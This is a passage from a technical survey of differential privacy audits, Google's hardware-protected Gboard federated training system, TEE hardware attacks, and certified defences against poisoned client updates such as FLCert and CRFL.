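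Many libraries also mishandled NaN ("not a number"). Any ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a check for whether a value exceeds the limit lets NaN through. Among the libraries tested for this, only Google's handled it correctly every time.

Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the parts of TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and OpenDP that they tested. Not every bug they describe weakens privacy. An error in SmartNoise's SQL tool made it overestimate privacy loss, which only reduces accuracy.

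A proof about the sampler can also miss some errors in how a program uses randomness. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) cites a correction to the differential privacy example that accompanies JAX, Google's numerical library. The example had reused a random key, which can make a program generate the same noise twice. An attacker who sees both results may be able to subtract the noise.

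The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but real programs then divide that sum by the batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this division can leak information if the batch size depends on who is in the data. The problem affects Opacus, Meta's widely used DP-SGD library.

Suppose the batch contains every record, 10 without a certain person and 11 with them. After the division, the noise on each weight is about 9% smaller if the person is present. An attacker could not detect this from one weight, but a million weights provide a million samples of the noise, enough to estimate its spread to within about 0.1%. The attacker, who by assumption knows all the other records, can subtract their gradients and work out the batch size from the noise that remains.

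Wang and colleagues calculate that, in some settings, an attacker who catches half of the members could keep the false-alarm rate below 20%, although the claimed guarantee put it above 40%. They also attacked four implementations, three of which use Opacus, and found that all four leaked more than the guarantee allows, though they tested only small datasets. Cebere and colleagues flag the same use of the dataset's size in Opacus but consider it a violation mainly for small datasets, while Wang and colleagues argue from theory that it can be one for large datasets too. Dividing by a fixed number that does not depend on the data avoids the problem. Using the dataset's size this way is also harmless under definitions of privacy that treat the size as public.

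### Turning an attack into a number

To audit a privacy claim, the auditor trains some models with a known example in the data and some without it, and then tries to tell which are which. The hit rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of models with the example that the auditor correctly identifies. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models without it that the auditor wrongly flags. If the system is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, no attack can beat

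$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

With $\delta$ near zero, a hit rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1% give $\varepsilon \ge \ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1 would be wrong.

Those rates are only estimates, so a cautious auditor uses the less favourable end of each one's margin of error. With 1,000 models of each kind, 200 hits and 10 false alarms, the 95% intervals extend down to 17.6% for the hit rate and up to 1.8% for the false positive rate, which lowers the bound to about 2.3. With 100 models of each kind, 20 hits and one false alarm, the bound drops to 0.8.

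This limit applies even to a perfect attack. If the auditor classifies all 2,000 models correctly, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 0.4%, so the audit cannot establish an $\varepsilon$ above about 5.6. Establishing an $\varepsilon$ of 8.9, the most that Google's theorem allowed for its 2022 Spanish model, would take about 27,000 models of each kind.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues audited a method from *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2022). Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, who developed the method, claimed that it reached 98.7% accuracy on handwritten digits with an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.07. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same set with one specially constructed example added.

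The attack correctly flagged 4,922 of the models trained on the extra example. If $\varepsilon$ were really as small as 0.07, the attack should also have wrongly flagged at least about 4,600 of the others. It wrongly flagged too few for the claimed guarantee to be true, so the official code had to be faulty. The auditors needed only the ordinary digits and one bad example to show this.

### Auditing a federated run

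Nobody can train a keyboard model 200,000 times on people's phones, and the auditor may not have the data needed to make a convincing fake example.

*CANIFE* (2022) reduced the computation needed for an audit by testing individual rounds. In one experiment, the server froze the model and ran 100 mock rounds, half of them with a fake client whose data the auditor had designed to stand out. The method measures how well the auditor can tell the two halves apart and extrapolates to the whole training run. The extrapolation assumes that every round samples clients at random, but real federated systems do not sample this way.

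*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) estimates privacy using only the training run that produces the model. The method adds fake clients, called canaries, each of which sends an update in a random direction. After training, it measures the angle between each canary's update and the final model. If the model has memorised a canary, the model will point slightly in the direction of that canary's update.

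The method doesn't need to train a model without the canaries, because the comparison can be calculated from geometry. In a model with $d$ weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any unrelated direction closely follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a million weights, the standard deviation is 0.001.

Suppose the server sums the updates once and adds noise of standard deviation 1 to every weight. Over a million weights, that noise has a length of about 1,000. Ignoring the other clients, a canary of length 1 will have an average cosine of about 1/1,000 with the result, which is one standard deviation above zero. In the theorem's worst case, one client also shifts the result by one standard deviation of the noise. The auditor can therefore measure the true privacy loss in a single run by averaging over many canaries.

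Andrew and colleagues prove that, for one such noisy sum, the estimate approaches the true $\varepsilon$ as the number of weights grows. In tests, the estimates matched true values of 10, 3 and 1. For a full training run, the estimate depends heavily on what the attacker sees. With little noise, it was high for an attacker with access to every intermediate model and far lower for one with access to only the final model. Andrew and colleagues suggest that modest noise may be enough when the attacker sees only the final model. This is encouraging about the risk from a stranger who only uses the keyboard, but less so about the risk from a hostile participant, because phones in training receive intermediate models.

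These figures are estimates rather than strict lower bounds because they rely on a bell curve fitted to the canaries' cosines. Andrew and colleagues support that fit with statistical tests but do not prove it. The method also measures how well a model memorises random updates, which real people's updates are not. An attacker may also have a better test than the cosine.

### What a clean audit is worth

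If an audit shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3, it refutes any claim of a smaller value. If it shows only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5, a claim of 1 may still be false, because the audit tried one attack on a few pairs of datasets, while the guarantee must hold for every pair and every attack.

An audit's result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited DP-SGD models with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 10, using only the finished models. They got much closer to that limit than earlier audits of this kind by choosing the worst possible starting weights, which the privacy theorem permits. Their estimates of $\varepsilon$ were 7.21 for handwritten digits and 6.95 for small photographs with samples of 1,000 images, and 6.48 and 4.96 with the full datasets. The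 audit cannot show whether a gap remains because the theorem overstates what such an attacker can learn or because a better attack exists.

More computing power would not solve the problem in general. Cebere and colleagues cite a result by Gilbert and McMillan (2018) that auditing an unrestricted algorithm from outside is computationally intractable. For example, suppose a deliberately bad program adds the right noise unless the data contains one particular 128-bit number, in which case it publishes everything. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs would have to guess the number from $2^{128}$ possibilities.

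Rare failures are just as hard to rule out. Suppose a company claims a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$, but its program publishes the whole dataset once in a billion runs. That is ten times more often than the claim allows, yet a tester would need about 3 billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. If the company claims $\delta = 0$, even a very rare failure violates the claim, so no fixed number of runs is enough to rule one out.

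Someone who reads the source code could quickly spot either trick. That is a strong argument for giving auditors the code, as Cebere and colleagues' tool requires, and for proofs, which cover all inputs at once. But a canary audit tests the training run that actually took place, which a proof about source code cannot do. This matters because trainers have a motive to leave out the noise, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes.

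## Google's 2026 training system and its hardware-backed privacy claims

Gboard's older privacy guarantees depended on Google's servers adding the promised noise, and phone owners could not check whether they did. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a training system in which phones release their data only to a published program running inside protected hardware. They say the system, which Google already uses to train keyboard models, provides externally verifiable differential privacy guarantees for the first time.

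In 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* suggested that phones might one day send raw data to such hardware. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) set out a general design, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) described a production version that computes usage statistics. The 2026 system can run any Python program, including one that trains a model.

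### Protected hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's operator. Google uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read everything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's chip encrypts this memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and detects attempts to tamper with it.

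The phone still needs to check which program is inside the protected virtual machine, which it does through a process called attestation. When the virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the AMD chip computes a hash of its initial contents. The hash is a short code that changes if the contents change. The processor signs a report containing this hash with a key derived from secrets that AMD built into the chip, and anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates. The program can also include its own public encryption key in the report, so the phone can check which program will be able to read data encrypted with that key.

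The chip's hash covers only the firmware that starts the virtual machine. In Google's design, the firmware hashes the operating system's core before starting it, and each layer hashes the next until the chain reaches the application. Eichner and colleagues say that a single expert could audit all of this firmware. The full stack is much harder to audit because it can include Linux and large machine-learning libraries.

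A hash identifies a file of machine code, which is very hard to read. Google therefore publishes the source code with instructions for a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file each time. An auditor can compile the source, hash the result and compare it with the hash in the attestation. Without this check, the auditor might read harmless source code while the server ran something else.

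Attestation does not show that the program is safe. As Asad and colleagues point out, the chip will correctly report the hash of a program with a backdoor, so the person checking must know which hashes belong to trustworthy software.

### From the phone to the model

The protection works in five steps:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that may run it.
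2. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs. It checks the service's attestation and confirms that both the service's software and the access policy are in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it cryptographically to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches the policy.
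5. The program trains the model inside the TEE and releases only results with noise added.

For larger jobs, the main TEE checks the attestations of other TEEs before passing work to them. Google's ordinary servers store the uploads and start the jobs, but they handle only encrypted data.

The log, called Rekor, is run by an independent non-profit. Entries are permanent, and outsiders can detect any attempt to remove one. This prevents Google from showing auditors one policy while giving selected phones another. It does not prevent Google from publishing a bad policy, which phones would accept because Google had signed it. The policy would remain in the log as evidence, but someone would have to notice it.

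Eichner and colleagues note that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor. In the March 2025 revision of their paper, they wrote that the production system did not yet use this option. Requiring the signature would be valuable because an auditor could then stop a bad policy before any phone uploaded data under it.

Google can keep part of the processing secret, such as a proprietary way of preparing each person's text. This need not weaken the guarantee, because differential privacy holds whatever each person's data looks like. But the secret code must process one person's data at a time and retain none of it afterwards. If it could carry information between people, it could copy one person's record into a thousand outputs, and the noise would be too small to hide that record because it is meant to hide only one contribution.

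The phone's own software is harder to check than the server's. Google has published the code that verifies attestations, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the apps containing it may be proprietary, or built in a way that outsiders cannot reproduce. Users therefore still depend on Google's app to check Google's server.

### Why the program must not run twice

Noise protects people only if the operator cannot keep repeating the same computation with fresh noise. Suppose a program publishes a count with noise of standard deviation 10. If the operator runs it 100 times and averages the results, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 1. The privacy losses also add up. A hundred independent training runs with $\rho = 0.215$ each would have a total $\rho$ of 21.5, enough for an attacker to tell with over 99.9% accuracy whether a phone took part.

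Reusing the same noise would not solve the problem. Eichner and colleagues describe an operator who runs the program once with a person's data and once without it. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the noise and leaves that person's contribution.

The key service prevents both attacks by recording each program's progress. A program must update this record at the same moment it releases a result. If the operator starts two copies from the same point, only one can update the record and release a result. Restarting the key service would erase the record, but it would also erase the decryption keys stored with it.

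Accidental crashes complicate this, because they should not waste weeks of training. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its state after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes during round 206, it is allowed to restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from round 199, because it would then release the model for round 200 again with different noise.

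### The live test

Daly and colleagues tested an English model from the new system on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best version had a $\rho$ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the simple conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7, down from 8.3. An attacker trying to guess whether a phone took part would be right at most 63% of the time, down from 71%.

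The new model had a neutral effect on typing speed and on how often people changed Gboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of the earlier model's two months. This is good evidence that the system works at scale, although Daly and colleagues do not give the size of any differences in typing. Google had trained an English model with a $\rho$ of 0.29 by 2025, so the improvement over its best earlier English model may be much less than threefold.

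The reduction in $\rho$ comes from collecting all the uploads before training begins, which lets the program space out each phone's turns. The hardware does not reduce $\rho$ by itself. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, the program can train for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any upload. In the older system, the spacing depended on when phones were available.

| English model after 5,000 rounds | Older system | New system |
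|---|---|---|
| Most turns for one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google could keep the same schedule with an ordinary database of everyone's typing, but its staff could then read that database. The protected hardware lets Google collect the data without giving staff that access.

More phones can contribute as well. For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, about twice the number of phones that contributed in the older system's 38-day run. During the older run, 20.5 million other phones were available at some point but never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model, so interruptions are now rare.

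The new system has not yet trained models much larger than phones could. By September 2026, its largest model had 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors, which would also have to be protected.

### Encrypted data in place of gradients

The biggest change of design is that phones now upload their training data, in encrypted form, instead of gradients or other updates.

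There is a strong argument that the new system protects people better. Gboard's older server received updates, or their exact sum, without noise. In the new system, Google's staff should see nothing until the program has added the noise. The permitted uses are fixed before the data leaves the phone, so Google cannot apply a new policy to old uploads. Fake clients are also less useful to an attacker, because the program adds all the noise itself.

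The main objection is that if the protection fails, an attacker who steals the decryption keys and the stored uploads gets the training data directly, possibly from millions of phones. If the phones sent only model updates, the attacker would still have to reconstruct the data from them, which may not work, and secure aggregation can leave the attacker with only a sum of the updates.

The keys also have to last for weeks. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the keys expire after 30 days, which covers both data collection and training. The key service is designed to delete expired keys, but Cheu and colleagues say outsiders cannot verify the deadline. A TEE has no easy access to a clock outside the operator's influence.

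Google could instead have tried to improve distributed differential privacy, which keeps the training data on the phone and does not depend on a chipmaker. Eichner and colleagues say this approach gives less accurate models for the same privacy, because the best algorithms use random sampling or cancelling noise, which is hard to arrange across many phones.

The new design looks clearly stronger than its predecessor against a curious employee or a hacker who controls Google's ordinary software. But many people understood federated learning to mean that training data stays on the device, and for these models the data leaves it, even though it is encrypted.

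### What outsiders can verify

"Externally verifiable" means that outsiders can find every access policy that phones might accept, read the training program, rebuild the software and compare the hashes. They can do this without a participating phone or Google's help. If the hardware works, these checks establish which program can access the data.

They must then judge whether the program is private. In a sample policy from Daly and colleagues, the program stops if its calculated $\rho$ exceeds 0.58. That limit is useful only if the program calculates $\rho$ correctly, clips everything a phone contributes and generates the right noise. Researchers have found bugs in each of these parts in other privacy software.

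Another program in the same paper could easily mislead a reader. It adds up numbers from phones and publishes the total plus a random whole number between −10 and 10. If an attacker knows that the other phones' numbers add up to 100, then without a certain phone the published result must lie between 90 and 110. If that phone contributes a 5, the result lies between 95 and 115, and about a quarter of the time it exceeds 110, which proves that the phone took part. The program therefore cannot satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with a small $\delta$ for any finite $\varepsilon$. Daly and colleagues included it only to show how data enters and leaves the system, and do not claim that it is private. But a TEE would attest to it in the same way as to a private program.

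Auditors also have to check what the guarantee protects. In the analytics system that Cheu and colleagues describe, the guarantee covers a single upload, so it protects everything a phone sends only if that phone uploads once. Software on the phone limits how often the phone uploads, and the server's attestation does not cover that software.

On the public evidence, Gboard's privacy guarantee is verifiable, but a limited search found no published outside review of the training program. Such a review may still exist. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed parts of Private AI Compute, a different Google system that runs AI models on protected servers, including how it matches software to entries in a public log. The review shows that Google is willing to let outsiders examine this kind of technology, but it did not assess Gboard's clipping, noise or privacy accounting.

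### TEE.fail

These privacy claims depend on the hardware protecting the secrets it holds. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that extracts secrets from protected programs on recent Intel and AMD servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built the equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. An earlier estimate for similar equipment was about $170,000.

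The attacker needs physical access to the machine. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and, in some cases, work out a secret key.

On an Intel machine with up-to-date security, the researchers extracted the keys behind attestation. They could then sign false reports that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. On AMD's newer chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide memory traffic from someone with access to the wiring.

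Neither AMD nor Intel treated this as a flaw it had to fix. AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but announced no mitigation, because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and in a related notice (2025) it advised people who rely on these machines to find out how well the machines are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last, since Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips.

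Google had excluded physical attacks from the start. In 2024, Eichner and colleagues explained that such attacks required great sophistication and had no known defence. TEE.fail greatly weakens the first reason, because Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build the equipment. The lack of a complete defence is still a practical reason to exclude physical attacks, but excluding them does not protect users.

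The exclusion matters more for Google than it would for a company renting someone else's servers. Asad and colleagues explain that cloud users normally distrust the operator's software but trust the same company not to attack the hardware. When Google trains Gboard in its own data centres, the company that users are trying to check also has physical access to the machines. Location checks, which some other services adopted after TEE.fail, help less here because they could confirm that a machine is in a Google data centre, but not that Google has not tampered with it.

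An attacker may not need to break into a data centre, because a key extracted from one chip can sign false reports about programs running elsewhere. A rogue employee with such a key and access to Google's internal systems might be able to impersonate the approved training program and ask the key service for decryption keys. Nothing unusual would appear in the public log. The key service could guard against this by accepting only chips on a list of known machines, as Chuang and colleagues recommend. The checks in Daly and colleagues' sample policy cover software and firmware versions but do not mention individual machines.

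In practice, an attacker would need several kinds of access at once, and Google has strong reasons to guard its data centres. Google describes physical hardening for Private AI Compute, but Daly and colleagues don't describe any for the keyboard system. So the hardware protects well against many attackers, but it can't give users proof that Google itself can't read their data.

### Software attacks and side channels

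*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips. The attack extracts the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys, so an attacker can forge an attestation for any firmware version without physical access to the chip. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed.

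That reply is unconvincing for anyone who relies on attestations from these chips. Google's sample policy requires a minimum firmware version, but a forged report can list a version that meets it. A safer policy would reject this generation of chips altogether. Daly and colleagues do not say whether Gboard's system accepts them.

Chipmakers can repair other flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that Google carried out with Intel. The reviewers found one vulnerability that let the hypervisor take full control of a protected virtual machine and four that could leak memory from Intel's security software. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

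AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) likewise describes a flaw that could let a privileged attacker tamper with protected programs, and lists firmware fixes. The new firmware version numbers appear in attestations, so a phone or key service can refuse a machine that lacks the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also lists updates against an attack that requires physical access, even though AMD considers such attacks out of scope.

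Side channels are harder to eliminate. These are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies which of these signs the operator of an Intel machine can observe, including a protected program's pattern of memory use. If a language model looks up each typed word in a table, the location of the lookup could reveal the word even though the memory is encrypted.

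AMD reviewed the same research for its own chips and responded in *TDXRay* that the techniques were already known and outside the threat model. It advised programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. That advice is sound for short cryptographic code but much harder to follow throughout a machine-learning system. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Google, say that existing defences either apply only to particular cases or are too slow for practical use.

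The differential privacy guarantee, with a $\rho$ of 0.215, limits only what someone can learn from the program's released results. It does not cover what the operator might learn by timing the program or watching its memory use, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet protect against such leaks. Eichner and colleagues propose combining TEEs with cryptographic protocols that split the secrets among several parties, so that a single hardware failure would not expose everyone's data. Google's SafetyCore system already combines the two, but only for statistics.

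## Poisoned updates and certified limits on their effect

Encryption, noise and protected hardware hide what each client contributes, but a hostile client can still send a harmful update. Suppose nine clients each send the number 1 and a tenth sends −100. The median is still 1, but the mean is −9.1, so a server that averages the updates lets one client reverse their direction.

An attacker can also steer the model precisely, using an attack called model replacement. A malicious client trains the model it wants, subtracts the current shared model from it, and multiplies the difference by the number of clients. The server divides by the same number when it averages the updates, so the new shared model is the attacker's model plus small changes from the honest clients. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) simulated this attack with 100 clients. With ordinary averaging, one to three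 malicious clients could make the model give the attacker's chosen answer for nearly every image with a small bright square in the corner.

### Replacing the average

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) defines two well-known alternatives to the mean besides the median. Both require the server to choose $f$, the maximum number of malicious clients it expects among the $n$ taking part.

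For the trimmed mean, the server discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each weight and averages the rest. With Krum, the server instead keeps only one client's whole update, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest other updates.

In the example, with $f = 1$, each honest client has seven neighbours that also sent 1, so its score is 0. The client that sent −100 scores $7 \times 101^2 = 71{,}407$, so Krum gives 1. The trimmed mean and the median also give 1.

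### Small changes and backdoors

These rules work well against absurd values, but real clients never agree exactly, so attackers can send harmful values that fall within the normal spread. Suppose seven honest clients send 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which average 3, and three malicious clients all send 5. The median of the ten values is 4.5. With $f = 3$, the trimmed mean is 4.25, and Krum chooses 5 because the malicious values give it close neighbours. The ordinary mean is 3.6, which is closer to the honest average than the result of any of the three robust rules.

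An attacker can repeat this small push in every weight and every round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists several published attacks that optimise updates to pass common defences, including LIE, which relies on small changes.

Backdoors are also hard to notice because testing the model on ordinary images shows no loss of accuracy. The server could search the finished model for a trigger, but no efficient search can find every possible backdoor.

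### The honest outlier

A better filter cannot fully solve the problem, because an honest client with unusual data can look exactly like an attacker.

Suppose nine general hospitals send 0 and a children's hospital sends 10. The correct average is 1 if the children's hospital is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so its answer will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. The median gives 0, which protects the model from an attacker but ignores the children's hospital. The model may work badly for children if no other hospital treats them.

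Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, state the general limit, which they adapt from earlier work. Let $G^2$ be a bound on the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the honest average. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, no training method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\, G^2 .$$

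The error is how far the model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. More rounds of training do not lower the floor on this error, and neither do more records per hospital if the hospitals' data still differ as much. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no guarantee is possible.

Allouah and colleagues also give an aggregation rule, SMEA, that matches the floor up to a constant factor when well under half of the clients are malicious. SMEA averages the $n-f$ updates that are most tightly clustered. With one malicious client among ten, the squared distance between its result and the honest average is at most 0.56 times the honest updates' variance in the direction where they vary most. With four malicious clients among ten, that factor rises to 24, which is too loose to be very useful.

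The server can do better if it has its own trustworthy data. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, prove a bound on the error when the server and just one client are honest, without needing to know how many others are malicious. The method doesn't need an honest majority because the server's data adds information that the updates alone do not contain. But it probably would not help the children's hospital if the server's data came only from adults.

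### FLCert: a vote among separate models

Bounds on the training error are also not enough to determine whether an attacker could have changed the model's answer for one particular patient, which a doctor would want to know. The average error can be small even if that answer was changed.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for individual predictions. In the simpler version of the scheme, the server divides the clients into groups by hashing their user IDs, and each group trains its own model independently. To classify an input, the server runs every model on it and takes the most common prediction.

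A malicious client can ruin its own group's model but cannot affect the others, so it can move at most one vote from the leading class to the runner-up. If 50 groups vote 36 to 14, ten malicious clients can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An eleventh could produce a tie at 25 each. FLCert breaks ties in favour of the lower class number, so the prediction is certified against 11 malicious clients if the leading class has the lower number and against 10 otherwise.

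In general, if the leading class $y$ has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $n_z$, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious clients is at most

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to $z$ and 0 otherwise.

The proof makes no assumption about the attack, the model or how similar the clients' data are. The server never tries to decide who is malicious, so it can't mistake an honest outlier for an attacker. Differences in the clients' data still narrow the margins by making the groups disagree more often.

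The certificate guarantees only that attackers cannot change the answer, which may be wrong even without an attack. Cao and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly and would still classify correctly after any attack by up to $m$ clients. They calculate it from models that only honest clients trained. An operator whose clients may already include attackers sees votes that those attackers have influenced, but can use the same counting to check whether replacing them with honest clients could change the result. If the observed vote is 36 to 14, replacing any ten clients with honest ones would not change the result.

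The guarantee holds only up to a certain number of malicious clients, so, like secure aggregation, it needs a registration system that keeps out fake clients. Cao and colleagues also rely on user IDs that cannot change after registration, so that a malicious client cannot move to another group.

### What the vote costs

In the main experiment, 1,000 clients formed 500 groups to classify handwritten digits. With 100 malicious clients, the certified accuracy was 81% when the digits were spread evenly among the clients. So for at least 81% of the test images, the correct digit led the runner-up by about 200 votes or more. When the digits were spread less evenly, the certified accuracy was at most 74%. An ordinary federated model had a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client, because that client can move a plain average anywhere.

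When nobody attacks, FLCert is less accurate than a single model trained on everyone's data, because each of its models learns from only one group of clients. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, that is about two clients per model. Using fewer groups makes each model more accurate but leaves fewer votes to outweigh an attacker's, so the operator has to trade accuracy against protection.

Training small groups need not take more work than training a single model. The small groups finished training in under 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for the single model. When Cao and colleagues limited each client to the same amount of work as in ordinary training, certified accuracy on the uneven data was 73%, one percentage point below the maximum.

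Using the result is more demanding, because the operator must store 500 models and run all of them for each prediction. Cao and colleagues call this manageable, which seems reasonable for a hospital server and a small classifier. It is much less realistic for a phone keyboard, where 500 copies of the 10-million-parameter model that Google trained in 2026 would have 5 billion parameters in total.

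Another version of FLCert picks each group at random, so a client can belong to several. In extreme cases it certifies predictions against more attackers, but its guarantee is statistical: in the experiments, the chance that any certificate in a test set was wrong was at most one in 1,000. On motion-sensor data from 30 people, this version with 15 groups could not certify any prediction against a single malicious client. With 500 groups of two, it certified some predictions against up to eight malicious clients, but required much more training.

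### CRFL: smoothing one model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains only one model. After each round except the last, the server clips the shared model's weights and adds random noise to them. After the last round, it clips the model and makes many noisy copies of it, which vote on each input. Clipping and noise keep a poisoned model statistically close to the clean one, so if the vote is clear enough, both give the same answer.

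This certificate is narrower than FLCert's. It covers only backdoors in which the attackers altered their training examples by no more than a certain amount. The analysis also assumes that all malicious clients attack once, in the same round, by training on the altered data and enlarging the resulting updates.

Cao and colleagues object that a real attacker can change its data without limit, or send an update that no training produced. By their measure, CRFL's certified accuracy falls to zero with one malicious client. The comparison is harsh, since CRFL never claimed to cover arbitrary attacks, but its standard is right for an open system, where the server does not control what clients send.

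Noise also reduces accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer backdoor attack called F3BA. Adding enough noise to defeat the attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

### Grouping clients with different data

FLCert's random groups work less well when clients have very different data. In Nakada and colleagues' experiments, each of the 100 clients had images of only two of the ten digits. A random group of about five clients might have no images of a 7, and its model would then never vote for 7.

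CARVY-FL avoids this by grouping clients whose updates differ. Each client first trains briefly and sends its update to the server, which clusters clients with similar updates. The server then builds each group by taking one client from every cluster, so that each group's data covers as many digits as possible.

With 50 training images per client and 20 groups, CARVY-FL's certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert, and above 60% with up to nine, compared with three. With no attackers, both methods were about 90% accurate. Grouping similar clients together instead gave only 27% accuracy, because no model learned to tell all the digits apart. On clothing images, CARVY-FL also tolerated up to about twice as many attackers as FLCert, though its results varied more between runs in some settings.

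Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could send a misleading first update to influence which cluster it joins. The server computes the clusters from everyone's updates, so it seems that one false update could also change which honest clients share a cluster. FLCert's counting argument requires groups without attackers to stay exactly as they would have been without the attack. The certified figures for CARVY-FL therefore hold only if attackers behave honestly until the groups are fixed. FLCert doesn't need this condition because it groups clients by their IDs.

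### Privacy as a limit on attackers

Differential privacy limits how much one client can change the trained model. Google used that limit to protect the client's privacy, but the same limit also restricts what a malicious client can do.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a certificate. Suppose training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private for whole clients, with $\delta = 0$ for simplicity. Replacing one honest client with a malicious one then changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Each further replacement adds another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ malicious clients can change the probability by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, a property called group privacy.

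Let $p_A$ be the model's confidence in its leading answer and $p_B$ its confidence in the runner-up, both averaged over the randomness of training. In the worst case, the attackers reduce the first to $e^{-k\varepsilon} p_A$ and raise the second to $e^{k\varepsilon} p_B$. The leading answer still wins if

$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{p_A}{p_B} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and confidences of 95% and 5%, the right-hand side is about 2.3, so the prediction is safe from two malicious clients.

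More privacy does not always mean more certified robustness. A smaller $\varepsilon$ increases the fraction in front of the logarithm, but the extra noise makes the model less confident, which shrinks the logarithm. Xie and colleagues found the best balance at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.63 when 200 clients trained a model to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The model was 97% accurate, and some predictions were certified against about four malicious clients. With their $\delta$ of 0.0029, even a perfectly confident model could not be certified against more than four.

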